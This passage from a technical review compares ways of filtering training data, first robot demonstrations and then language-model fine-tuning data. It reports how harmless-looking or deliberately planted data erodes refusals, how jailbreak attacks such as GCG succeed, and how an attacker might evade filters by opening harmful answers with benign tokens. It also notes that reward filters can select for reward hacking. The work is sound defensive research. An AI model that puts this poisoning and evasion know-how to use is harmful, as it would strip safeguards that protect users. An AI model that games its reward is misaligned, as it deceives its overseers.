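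The method classified an average of 99.6% of episodes correctly across 12 datasets, compared with 89.7% and 88.3% for two standard positive-unlabelled methods. The gap was widest for a real three-fingered robot lifting a cube, where accuracy was 99.2% versus 69.4% and 64.8%. Policies cloned from the selected episodes had a total normalised score of 9.76 across the 12 datasets, compared with 8.70 for DWBC and 5.55 for policies cloned from all episodes.

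The researchers counted an episode as positive only if it came from one particular expert, so high accuracy in these figures means that the classifier recognised that expert's style. Two of the datasets mixed that expert's episodes with those of a second expert who performed about as well but had different habits. The filter discarded the second expert's episodes with 99.0% accuracy on a simulated four-legged robot and 99.7% on a simulated humanoid.

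Plain cloning struggles when two experts act differently in the same situation, and discarding the second expert's episodes raised its score from 0.73 to 0.79 on the four-legged robot and from 0.69 to 0.85 on the humanoid. But a decision transformer, a network that predicts actions from earlier steps and a target reward, scored 0.84 and 0.88 on the unfiltered data, so the second expert's episodes were useful to a learner that could handle both experts' behaviour.

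The cube tasks also relied on a reward. The researchers trusted the 0.4% of episodes with the highest scores. This is convenient if the reward is sound, but if it is a flawed proxy, the trusted episodes would include reward hacking, and each further round of filtering would select more episodes like them.

### A guarantee and its limits

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, apply the ratio to recordings damaged by sensor faults or attackers. They train the policy on the pool alone and use the vetted episodes only to compute weights. To keep training stable, they clip the weights to between 0.001 and 2.

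They prove that the weighted loss stays close to the loss on clean data, and that the guarantee can be independent of how much of the pool is corrupt. This requires the floor and the cap to introduce no bias. If α is the corrupt share, the pool's distribution is

p(e) = (1 − α) p_clean(e) + α p_bad(e),

so the true weight p_clean(e)/p(e) can be as high as 1/(1 − α). The cap must be at least that high, and the floor must not exceed the smallest true weight.

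A cap of 2 meets its condition only up to 50% contamination. The true weight can reach 2.5 at 60% and 5 at 80%. The paper's tests run at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, so the condition on the cap fails at the three highest levels. The floor fails whenever the pool contains a purely bad episode, one that clean behaviour would never produce, because that episode's true weight is 0.

The failure does limited harm in practice. If clean and bad episodes never overlap, every clean episode in a pool with 80% contamination should have a weight of 5, but the cap cuts them all to 2. The clean episodes keep the same weights relative to each other. The bad episodes, at 0.001 each, supply only about 0.2% of the total weight, so a perfect classifier would still produce a nearly clean training set without the guarantee.

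The theorem does not cover the results at 100% contamination, because no finite cap satisfies its condition and its proof assumes that the pool contains every kind of clean episode. Those results are still surprisingly good. With noise in every episode's actions, weighted cloning scored above 10,000 on a simulated running robot, while plain cloning scored about 2,500. Pandian and Baheri attribute success against this kind of noise to the classifier's ability to identify corrupted episodes, but at this level the pool has no clean episodes to favour.

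Plain cloning also lost 40% to 50% of its performance after the researchers shuffled the recorded next states in every episode. This is puzzling because its loss uses only the current state and action, so the shuffling shouldn't matter unless it also altered the states used for training. By the paper's formula, plain cloning keeps 68% of its performance at 40% contamination, but the paper then states that it falls below 50% at about that level. Weighted cloning reportedly kept over 80% of its performance at up to 60% contamination, which is promising but needs independent replication.

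Those tests used a large reference set, 20% of the expert episodes. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) studied scarce trusted data by pairing trusted sets of various sizes with a pool of one million samples. They found that an ordinary classifier learned slowly and unstably when the imbalance was severe. A network can nearly memorise a handful of trusted episodes, and then it behaves much like the lookup table that Li and colleagues warn about.

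Yoon and Seo add a term to the training loss that pulls the classifier's output towards a separate estimate of q/(q + p). To get that estimate, they train one policy on the trusted set and one on the pool, then multiply each policy's probability for an action by an estimate of how often the situation occurs. This made training faster and more stable, but it needs the separate density estimates that Li and colleagues wanted to avoid. The method worked on simulated bodies with compact state descriptions, and it would be harder to use with camera images.

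### Distance to the nearest trusted example

Du and colleagues avoid the imbalance problem in behaviour retrieval, the method from the nut-and-peg example, because they don't train a classifier at all. Their compressing network is an autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, here the moments in the pool. If z is a moment's compressed version with the action attached to it again, the raw score of a pool moment x is

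F(x) = −min ‖z_x − z_t‖ over all trusted moments t,

and the rescaled score is

S(x) = (F(x) − F_min) / (F_max − F_min),

where F_min and F_max are the lowest and highest raw scores in the pool.

The action appears twice, once inside the compressed list and once on its own, because this made different behaviours easier to separate. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their classifier made almost no use of the action when it received raw situations and actions side by side, because the situation contained far more numbers. They fixed this by compressing the situation first. A safety filter with this fault would give about the same score to a robot that sets a cup down and one that throws it from the same position.

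Rescaling also makes each score depend on the moment in the pool farthest from the trusted set. Suppose the closest moment is at distance 0 and the farthest is at distance 10. A moment at distance 4 then scores 0.6. If someone adds a corrupted recording at distance 40, the same moment scores 0.9 and passes a threshold of 0.7 that it failed before.

*Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (Xie, Chand and colleagues, 2025) connects this distance to the density ratio. You can estimate how common a moment is under trusted behaviour by placing a small bell curve on every trusted moment and adding up the curves' heights at that moment. As the curves get narrower, the nearest one makes up nearly all of the sum, so ranking by this estimate becomes the same as ranking by distance to the nearest neighbour. Distance therefore approximates q(e) and leaves out p(e).

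Suppose a pool has 900 grasping moments and 100 insertion moments, all equally close to a trusted set in which grasping and insertion are equally common. Filtering by distance keeps all 1,000 moments, so the policy trains on nine grasps for every insertion. Weighting by the density ratio, which is a moment's density in the trusted set divided by its density in the pool, gives each grasp a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each insertion 0.5/0.1, or 5, so each group has a total weight of 500. Xie and colleagues estimate both densities with bell curves and use their ratio to choose the data. The correction matters most when the hardest part of a task is also the rarest in the pool, but a very small denominator magnifies any error in the estimates.

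Neither version can make up for a poor feature space. An autoencoder learns to preserve whatever helps it reconstruct the recording, which may have little to do with the task. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a pool of 80 successful episodes in which a real arm picked up and placed a peach, a mango, a snack or some gum. The ten trusted episodes showed a banana. A policy trained on the half of the pool chosen by behaviour retrieval succeeded with the banana in only 20% of trials.

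The rankings also varied between runs with different random seeds. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, behaviour retrieval scored 0.33 and a variant that compares motion between video frames scored 0.70. Lee and colleagues suspect that the variety of objects made the autoencoder worse at representing how the arm moved.

### Influence on trusted demonstrations

Lee and colleagues' method, QoQ, scores an episode by whether training on it would make trusted actions more likely. It needs a trained policy π and trusted demonstrations that were not used to train it.

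A small training step of size ε on a pool action a in situation s moves the policy's parameters by ε∇log π(a|s). To a first approximation, this changes the log-probability of a trusted action a′ in situation s′ by

ε ∇log π(a′|s′) · ∇log π(a|s).

If the two gradients point the same way, imitating the pool action also teaches the trusted one. QoQ scales both gradients to length 1, so their dot product is a similarity between −1 and 1. Each pool action's score is its highest similarity to any trusted action, and an episode's score is the average over its steps. A full influence calculation would also account for how the rest of the training data shapes the parameters, but Lee and colleagues leave that out because it takes too much computation for large networks.

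Taking the highest similarity matters because a demonstration contains several kinds of movement. How a robot reaches for a banana is little help in judging its later release, so averaging similarity over all trusted moments adds noise. On the banana-grasping task, taking the highest similarity gave cleaner data and a better policy than averaging.

In simulation, the pool contained 100 episodes in which an arm put a can in the correct bin and 100 in which it failed. With ten successful episodes as the trusted set, 99.4% of the steps that QoQ selected came from successful episodes, compared with 67.8% for behaviour retrieval. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of trials, compared with 76.0% for the best rival. When a real arm had to grasp a banana, with 60 successes and 40 failures in the pool, the corresponding rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. In the test where the pool included other objects,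 QoQ's success rate was 93.3%.

Some choices in these experiments favoured QoQ. In the can task, the researchers removed the reaching movement from QoQ's trusted episodes because the reach was the same in good and bad episodes. They left it in for the rival methods, which did poorly without it. In both tests with failures in the pool, they also gave each method the true number of successes as the number of episodes to keep. An engineer with an unlabelled pool wouldn't know that number and might not know which part of the movement to cut.

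Purity didn't fully explain the policies' performance either. In simulation, the method based on motion between video frames selected less pure data than behaviour retrieval, at 56.9%, but produced a better policy. Bedi's audits of such scores examine this kind of mismatch.

Du and colleagues had good results from selecting single moments, but Lee and colleagues found that it made QoQ perform worse. Grasping moments filled the selection and pushed out the reaching movements that the robot also needed. Scoring whole episodes solved this, but an episode's average can hide brief dangerous behaviour. For example, if 195 steps of a 200-step episode score 0.9 and five dangerous steps score 0, the episode averages about 0.88 and ranks above a harmless but slightly unusual one that scores 0.85 throughout. Also checking each episode's lowest-scoring stretch could help catch brief, severe faults, though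 single-step scores are noisy.

QoQ can also use bad examples. For a cabinet-opening task without a trusted set, Lee and colleagues ran a policy trained on the whole pool and recorded five successes and 15 failures. They scored each demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures, weighting each similarity by the number of runs it was based on. Training on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations out of 150 worked better than training on all of them.

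### Scoring by effect on success

Even perfect imitation of trusted actions, one step at a time, doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes the job. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore score demonstrations by their estimated effect on the policy's success rate. They train a policy on everything, let it attempt the task, and give each attempt τ a return R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. A demonstration ξ then gets the score

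Ψ(ξ) = average over attempts of (R(τ)/H) Σ I((s′, a′), (s, a)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ in the attempt and every action a in the demonstration, and H is the number of steps. The influence I estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action a′ if training gave slightly more weight to action a. A demonstration gains credit for encouraging actions that occurred in successes and loses credit for encouraging actions that occurred in failures.

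The method replaces the trusted set with test runs, each labelled as a success or failure. Agia and colleagues used 100 runs in simulation and 25 on real robots. These are too few to estimate each demonstration's effect precisely, but a filter only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones.

One test of CUPID shows how a plausible trusted set could mislead a similarity filter. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, and two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin while the rest picked it up and placed it. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. If an engineer had vetted sliding demonstrations before the change,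 a similarity filter would probably have kept demonstrations of the strategy that no longer worked.

In another test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background in the training data, so the policy tended to pull horizontally when the background was white. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84% by removing some of those demonstrations. A similarity score can't detect this problem if each demonstration is good on its own and the fault lies in how they combine.

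Agia and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by how closely their situations resembled those in successful attempts. This was relatively ineffective on mixed-quality data, because successes and failures passed through similar situations. Human judgements of quality were also an imperfect guide, since policies trained on CUPID's selections matched or beat those trained on the demonstrations with the highest quality labels. On a task that used the square nut, removing almost any demonstration hurt performance, so even a good ranking could not help much.

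Demo-SCORE, from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, uses test runs in a simpler way. The researchers train a policy on all demonstrations and save copies of it at several points during training. Each copy attempts the task, and a small classifier learns to predict from a single situation whether the attempt will succeed. A demonstration's score is the classifier's average predicted chance of success over its situations,

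S(ξ) = (1/T) Σ P(success | s_t),

where T is the number of steps. It stays if its score exceeds the average prediction for the situations in the test runs.

Filtering the demonstrations raised the policy's success on the square nut task from 79.9% to 94.4%, averaged over six mixtures of demonstrations, even though all the original demonstrations had succeeded. Success was still 92.0% when the classifier was trained on ten attempts from each saved copy of the policy. On four real tasks, success rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. When the task was to pick up a marker pen, the filter tended to remove demonstrations in which the robot gripped the edge of the cap.

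The classifier can easily learn quirks of one version of the policy, so the researchers check it on attempts from a later version. Without that check, the average on the square nut fell to 88.5%. The method also needs both successes and failures, so it could not run on the recycling-bin task, where the first policy failed every time, whereas CUPID could learn from failures alone. In the bookshelf test, Agia and colleagues report that Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute failures to the book on top instead of the background colour. The filter may also reduce the range of situations the policy can handle.

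CUPID and Demo-SCORE can find demonstrations that look fine to a reviewer but make the trained policy worse. Both methods require running a policy trained on the unfiltered data, which may be dangerous outside a simulator, and both rely on the success label. If that label is a flawed proxy, they can select for reward hacking, just as reward filtering does.

| Score | What it needs | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
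| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood under a trusted policy | Enough trusted episodes to train a competent policy, and a rule for unfamiliar situations | Odd actions in familiar situations | Any action in an unfamiliar situation, under the automatic pass |
| Trusted-versus-pool classifier | Trusted episodes, a pool, and a classifier that generalises smoothly | Consistent departures from trusted behaviour, including harmless differences in style | Faults that the trusted set shares |
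| Distance to the nearest trusted example | Trusted episodes and features that give actions enough weight | Moments unlike every trusted moment | Faults that the features don't register, or that resemble one bad trusted moment |
| Influence on trusted demonstrations (QoQ) | Held-out trusted episodes, a trained policy and its gradients | Episodes that pull the policy away from trusted actions | Brief faults in long episodes, and strategies that fail only when the robot uses them |
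| Influence on success (CUPID) | Test runs, a success label and gradients | Demonstrations that lead to failure, even if they look good | Unsafe behaviour that the label counts as success |
| Classifier of successful situations (Demo-SCORE) | Test runs with both successes and failures | Strategies that pass through situations typical of failure | Wrong actions in situations common to success and failure, and unsafe behaviour that the label counts as success |

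## Scoring fine-tuning data for language models

Even correct and polite answers can make a language model less safe when it is fine-tuned on them, whereas a bad robot demonstration usually looks bad to someone who knows the task. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned a chat model on 100 harmless episodes they had selected. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complies with in a safety test, rose above 70%, compared with 13% after training on 100 random episodes.

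None of the selected episodes contained harmful content. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were unusually common among them. That study used models that are now old, but later researchers found the same weakness in newer ones.

### Why harmless answers can weaken refusals

One explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to do whatever a prompt asks. Junbo Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B in *DataShield*, a paper separate from the multi-model method of the same name. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. The researchers found one direction in these numbers that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another that separates responses that comply from responses that refuse. In the middle layers, the two directions were almost at right angles, so a model can represent a request as harmful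 and still comply with it.

Fine-tuning on harmless data had roughly that effect. Harmful and harmless prompts stayed easy to tell apart, but the representations of harmful prompts moved well towards compliance. This shift accompanied the loss of refusals, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

A filter that reads only the text will miss such episodes, because a bulleted packing list contains nothing toxic. In one test, *GradShield* mixes 100 episodes that give the model a new, more obedient identity into 1,000 dialogue summaries. Without a filter, the fine-tuned model complied with 75% of harmful requests. Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, reduced this to 53%, and OpenAI's moderation filter reduced it to 29%. The results varied a lot between training runs. The researchers also planted these episodes, so the test resembles an attack more than it resembles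 ordinary data.

Text filters are still worth running. When the planted episodes were openly harmful questions and answers, Llama Guard cut attack success from 98% to 7%.

### Two-sided scoring

The method from He et al. compares each episode in the pool with two reference sets built from the same harmful requests. The unsafe set pairs each request with an answer that complies, and the safe set pairs it with a refusal. An episode's score is its similarity to the unsafe set minus its similarity to the safe set, and the filter removes the episodes with the highest scores. The safe set is the trusted set. Most of the robot filters have no unsafe set.

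The comparison can use gradients, as QoQ does with robot demonstrations. Two episodes with similar gradients teach the model similar things, even if one is about cooking and the other about burglary. The score is

score(z) = g(z) · g_unsafe − g(z) · g_safe

where g(z) is the gradient of episode z, and g_unsafe and g_safe are the average gradients of the two reference sets. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. He and colleagues used only the first ten tokens, or word pieces, of each response. This makes the signal cleaner, but an attacker could write ten harmless tokens and put the harmful material after them.

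The same subtraction works with hidden representations, which describe how the model encodes an episode rather than how training on it would change the model. They take less compute because the text only has to pass through the model once. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both lists to length 1, as in QoQ.

Suppose that a representation has just two numbers, one for how close the topic is to the harmful requests and one for compliance. (Real ones have thousands of numbers, without such neat meanings.) The unsafe average is (0.8, 0.6) and the safe average is (0.8, −0.6). Three invented episodes then score as follows:

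| Episode | Representation | Similarity to unsafe | Similarity to safe | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful explanation of a chemical hazard | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Eager list of party games | (0, 1) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Refusal | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

A filter that used only similarity to unsafe answers would remove the chemistry explanation first, because of its topic. The two-sided score removes the party games instead. Both references have the same topic value, so subtracting one similarity from the other cancels the topic and leaves only the difference between complying and refusing.

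The multi-model *DataShield* paper compares one-sided and two-sided scores on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. The filters removed 20% of the episodes. These are the attack success rates of three models afterwards, on a set of harmful requests called HEx-PHI:

| Model | No filter | Random removal | Unsafe references only | Safe references only | Both, using averages |
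| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.6% | 27.2% | 37.8% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Phi-3 medium | 64.5% | 61.8% | 54.3% | 42.7% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.2% | 22.7% | 37.2% | 29.4% | 18.1% |

Scoring by safe references alone is the closest match to the robotics filters. It clearly beat random removal on Phi-3, made almost no difference on Qwen3, and did worse on Gemma 3. Using both safe and unsafe references worked best on all three models. These results suggest that a set of good answers alone may not reliably protect a chatbot.

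### LARF, step by step

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns the representation version into a method called LARF, which first looks for the layer that matters most for refusals.

The researchers used harmless requests that sound risky, such as one about how to "kill time", because small changes to a model easily tip its response to these. For each layer, they strengthened the weights by 10% and counted the refusals, then weakened them by 10% and counted again. They repeated this with 20%. The layer's sensitivity is

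k = the larger, over α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, of (refusals at 1 + α − refusals at 1 − α) / α.

If a layer gives 60 refusals when strengthened by 10% and 20 when weakened by 10%, the result is (60 − 20)/0.1 = 400. If the counts at 20% are 70 and 10, the result is (70 − 10)/0.2 = 300, so k is the larger result, 400. The layer with the highest k was the 13th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5.

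Next, LARF runs the unsafe and safe references through the model, records the chosen layer's output at the end of each text, and averages the outputs for each set. It then records the same layer's output for every episode in the pool, computes the cosine similarity to each average, and subtracts one similarity from the other. To check the choice of layer, the researchers selected 1,000 episodes using each layer of Llama 3 from the 11th to the 31st. Training on the 13th layer's selection reduced safety the most.

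They then tested the score in two ways, first by training only on the episodes with the worst scores. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 complied with 3.5% of the requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. After training on the 1,000 worst-scored episodes from Alpaca, it complied with 39%. Random sets of 1,000 gave 18.5%, so a good part of the increase occurred even without selecting the worst episodes. Training on the 1,000 best-scored episodes gave 0%.

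The other test is closer to how people would use a filter. The researchers took 10,000 episodes each from a coding, a medical and a mathematical dataset, removed the 2,000 worst-scored, and trained on the rest. The table compares this with removing 2,000 at random. Attack success here means the share of responses to harmful requests that GPT-4o gave the worst possible rating.

| Model | Code: random → LARF | Medicine: random → LARF | Maths: random → LARF |
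| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 28.00% → 22.00% | 29.25% → 28.75% | 18.75% → 18.00% |
| Llama 3.1 | 14.50% → 10.25% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 14.50% → 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.50% → 31.50% | 25.75% → 20.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

The gains range from 0 to 6 percentage points and average about 2.7. The paper states that LARF improved every combination, but there was no gain for Llama 3.1 on maths. Task performance hardly changed.

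These results are compatible with the dramatic Alpaca results. Training only on the worst episodes shows that the score can find damaging data. Removing those episodes helps only as far as they do more damage than the 8,000 that remain, and random data also do damage. Li and colleagues accept that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

The results also depend on the dataset. In the multi-model *DataShield* paper's tests, models trained on Alpaca or Dolly had an average attack success rate of 24.9% after LARF removed 20% of the data, compared with 42.4% after random removal. Broad instruction collections may contain more of what LARF detects than a set of maths problems does.

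LARF may partly be detecting format. Of the 1,000 worst-scored Alpaca episodes for Llama 3.1, 872 had point-by-point answers, compared with 276 in an average thousand. The worst-scored episodes were also longer, at 349 tokens compared with 138. Li and colleagues suggest that models usually refuse briefly, so training on long, structured answers disrupts this behaviour.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that an engineer can pick damaging data without harmful examples to compare it with. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of similar episodes and drew 100 episodes at random from a cluster of list questions. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on these harmed its safety 15.7% more than fine-tuning it on the 100 episodes closest to harmful answers. A filter that removed lists might therefore get some of LARF's benefit, but a chatbot's training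 data should include some lists.

### SafeTulu

*Follow the Gradient* applies gradient scoring to a far larger pool, the 939,343 fine-tuning episodes in the popular public dataset Tulu 3. A full gradient has one number for every parameter in the model, which is too many to store for each episode. So the researchers calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Preparing the whole dataset for scoring took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

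Their reference set held 43,469 unsafe responses from the SafeRLHF dataset and no safe ones. They grouped these into clusters and compared each episode with the closest cluster, so an episode could score highly by resembling just one kind of harmful response. They removed the top-scoring 20% and called the rest SafeTulu.

The researchers then trained four models, three times each, on every version of the data. They attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives the average attack success rates:

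| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed at random | Removed by a model acting as judge | Removed by two-sided gradients | SafeTulu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline claim is that SafeTulu cuts attack success "by up to 22%". This is the relative drop for Qwen3, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger relative drop of 40%, but that was only 4.7 points, and removing data at random lowered the rate by 2 points on its own.

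SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, which builds up to a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. The improvements over the full dataset were smaller, between 3.0 and 6.7 points. At least 36% of these attacks still succeeded against each of the four models, so I would not call any of them safe.

Filtering cost the models little ability. These are their scores, in per cent, after training on all of Tulu 3 and then on SafeTulu:

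| Model | General knowledge | Following instructions | School maths | Harder maths | Coding | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 19.8 → 22.4 | 37.2 → 46.1 | 52.6 → 58.1 | 26.3 → 32.7 | 37.8 → 40.2 | 24.1 → 27.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.3 → 15.8 | 43.8 → 43.4 | 33.4 → 32.6 | 14.3 → 14.7 | 24.9 → 25.6 | 19.3 → 19.8 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 14.4 → 13.6 | 38.0 → 38.0 | 35.2 → 36.7 | 9.9 → 9.1 | 12.7 → 12.7 | 22.6 → 23.0 |
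| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 → 31.6 | 66.9 → 66.1 | 68.5 → 67.5 | 40.0 → 41.7 | 55.3 → 55.2 | 45.1 → 45.9 |

The filter probably explains little of Qwen3's apparent improvement in every score. Qwen3's results varied widely between runs on the full dataset, and removing data at random also raised its instruction-following score to 45.2% and its harder maths score to 31.2%. The other three models' scores moved by at most 2.3 points.

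The comparison with the judge needs care because many of the judge's removals may have been random. The judge, Qwen3 8B, rated every episode for safety from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven different subsets, including maths, code and tables. Such similar rates suggest that nearly all the episodes in those subsets got the same score and were removed at random. If so, the judge had flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, and nearly three quarters of its removals were random. When each filter removed just 5% of the data, Llama 3.2 1B's attack success was 35.0% with gradients and 36.3% with the judge, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Gradients have the advantage that they can still rank episodes in which a judge finds nothing wrong.

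In NuminaMath, a set of maths problems, removed episodes contained Python error messages 1.71 times as often as kept episodes. The filter also tended to remove word problems solved in prose instead of algebra, and simple requests for a Python function. It tended to keep calculus problems. The researchers suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that these patterns are tentative. The patterns are also hard to reconcile with LARF's long lists, since the removed episodes were clearly shorter in six of the eleven main subsets.

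The filter also removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, even though both subsets are meant for safety training. One removed episode is a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. A score based only on unsafe references can't give an episode credit for refusing, so this may be the topic problem from the chemistry example. SafeTulu still beat the two-sided gradient filter on all four models. But the two filters differ in other ways too, such as the use of clusters instead of one average, so the result doesn't show that safe references are useless. Adding them to the SafeTulu method would test whether they help.

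### GradShield, DataShield and SEAL

*GradShield* replaces the unsafe answers with a direct measure of whether the model is about to refuse. Given a harmful request, the model assigns a score to every possible first word of its response. Refusals often start with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant answers often start with "Sure". The measure S is the score for "I" minus the score for "Sure", and an episode's harmfulness is

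h(x) = g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

where L(x) is the training loss on episode x, ∇ denotes a gradient, and g stands for the training algorithm's usual adjustments. A training step of size η moves the parameters by −η g(∇L(x)), so it changes S by about −η h(x). A positive h means that learning from the episode makes a refusal less likely.

The researchers tested whether an attacker could fool this measure by starting every harmful answer with "I can help with this". The model trained on unfiltered data complied with every harmful request, while the model trained on filtered data complied with 7%. *GradShield* also reduced attack success to 1% on the obedient-identity data, which Llama Guard and OpenAI's filter had handled poorly.

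The multi-model *DataShield* keeps the two reference sets but doesn't reduce each to a single average. Harmful answers about malware and about fraud may differ from refusals in different ways, and averaging blurs them together. For each set, the method finds the 16 directions that best account for its representations. It then measures how much of an episode's representation lies along those directions:

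φ = (length of the part along the directions)² / (length of the whole)².

If a representation is (3, 4) and the only direction is the first axis, φ is 9/25, or 0.36. The episode's risk is φ for the unsafe directions minus φ for the safe ones, averaged over three models. (A variant of the method masks risky passages instead of deleting whole episodes.)

*SEAL* (2024) learns which episodes to keep by solving two nested training problems. The inner problem fine-tunes a model on the pool, with a weight on each episode. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does well on a separate set of safe data. Episodes that make the model worse on the safe data lose weight. Of these methods, SEAL is the closest to a filter that uses only a trusted set, but it takes a lot of compute. When Li and colleagues filtered Alpaca for Llama 3.1, SEAL took six hours on eight processors, while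 LARF took half an hour on one.

The *DataShield* paper includes the broadest comparison. Averaging its results over four models, two datasets and two safety tests gives these attack success rates, with 20% of the data removed in each case:

| Filter | Average attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 48.0% |
| Random removal | 42.4% |
| SEAL | 29.7% |
| Two-sided gradients | 29.6% |
| LARF | 24.9% |
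| DataShield | 15.1% |

The strongest rival, a method called SOT that compares data with both safe and harmful references, averaged 23.7%. GradShield was not in the comparison.

SEAL did much worse in *GradShield*'s tests. With openly harmful episodes planted in the data, the attack success rate was 98% with or without SEAL. Researchers with a competing method ran both sets of tests and had to choose the safe data that SEAL learned from, so neither result settles how well SEAL can work.

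### Safety training that resembles the task

All these methods take the model's original safety training as given. Hsiung and colleagues asked whether the choice of safety data affects how well refusals survive later fine-tuning. They took a version of Llama 2 with no chat training and fine-tuned it on a mixture of general instruction data and 5,000 safety episodes, which were refusals and other safe responses to harmful prompts. One model learned from the safety episodes whose representations were most similar to those of a later fine-tuning task, and another learned from the least similar.

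Before fine-tuning, both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful output on roughly 7% of test prompts. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the figure was 44.7% for the version with similar safety data and 39.7% for the other. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, it was 39.0% and 35.7%. The two versions of the 13-billion-parameter model differed by 10.33 points after fine-tuning on the summaries, but they weren't equally safe to begin with, so some of that gap may have already existed.

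The researchers think that safety training on a narrow range of data produces refusals that similar data can easily overwrite. The one exception was that when the later data were openly harmful, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with dissimilar safety data, at 69.7% compared with 67.0%. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Using all 7,774 episodes lowered the Alpaca figure to 32.3%, below the figure for either selection of 5,000.

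This finding casts doubt on the idea that episodes similar to safe data are safe to train on. An episode can share the topic or format of the safety data without containing a refusal, and training on it may weaken the model's refusals. Two-sided scoring partly addresses this by cancelling out what the safe and unsafe references share. A company that offers fine-tuning could also choose, from several safe models, the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's data, but it would need access to the safety data, which developers often keep private.

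### What the scores depend on

Every method here except SEAL relies on some knowledge of unsafe behaviour. LARF, both DataShields and the gradient filters need harmful answers, and GradShield needs a harmful request and a word that signals compliance. Public datasets supply these for familiar dangers such as malware or fraud. Nobody can collect unsafe references for a failure that nobody has anticipated, and comparison with trusted behaviour alone was most appealing for such failures. *Follow the Gradient* states that its tests covered only general safety and not specific faults such as flattery.

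The scores also depend on the model that computes them. SafeTulu's scores came from a Qwen model and still helped Llama and Olmo. The same researchers also tried to distinguish insecure code from secure code by its similarity to the harmful outputs of models trained on insecure code. A Qwen model's gradients gave an AUROC of 0.604 (0.5 is chance) with its own harmful outputs, but 0.247 with a Mistral model's, so the ranking was mostly backwards. Mistral's gradients worked almost as well with Qwen's outputs as with its own.

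Computing the scores with the model that will be fine-tuned, rather than with another model, doesn't always help. In the *DataShield* paper's tests on Dolly, it lowered the attack success rate for Phi-3 on HEx-PHI from 38.6% to 21.5% with two-sided gradients and from 28.1% to 20.1% with LARF. For Gemma 3, it raised the rate from 12.2% to 19.8% with two-sided gradients and from 16.5% to 23.1% with SEAL. Whichever model computed the scores, an engineer therefore has to fine-tune the intended model on the filtered data and test whether it still refuses harmful requests.

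## Setting the threshold: discard, down-weight or repair

Once a program has scored the pool, someone has to choose a cutoff score. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 episodes, of which 500 are bad. A lenient filter that keeps 90% of the good episodes and 20% of the bad ones leaves 8,650 episodes, of which 100 (1.16%) are bad. A strict filter that keeps 60% of the good episodes and 5% of the bad ones leaves 5,725, of which 25 (0.44%) are bad.

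The extra safety requires discarding many more good episodes. The lenient filter discards 950 good episodes to remove 400 bad ones, or about 2.4 good episodes for each bad one. Switching to the strict filter removes another 75 bad episodes but discards another 2,850 good ones, or 38 for each.

If b is the bad share of the pool, g is the share of good episodes that the filter keeps, and m is the share of bad episodes that it misses, the bad share afterwards is

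b′ = bm / (bm + (1 − b)g).

In any pool, the lenient filter divides the ratio of bad to good episodes by 4.5 and the strict filter divides it by 12. The result therefore depends on how common bad episodes were at the start:

| Bad share at the start | After the lenient filter | After the strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
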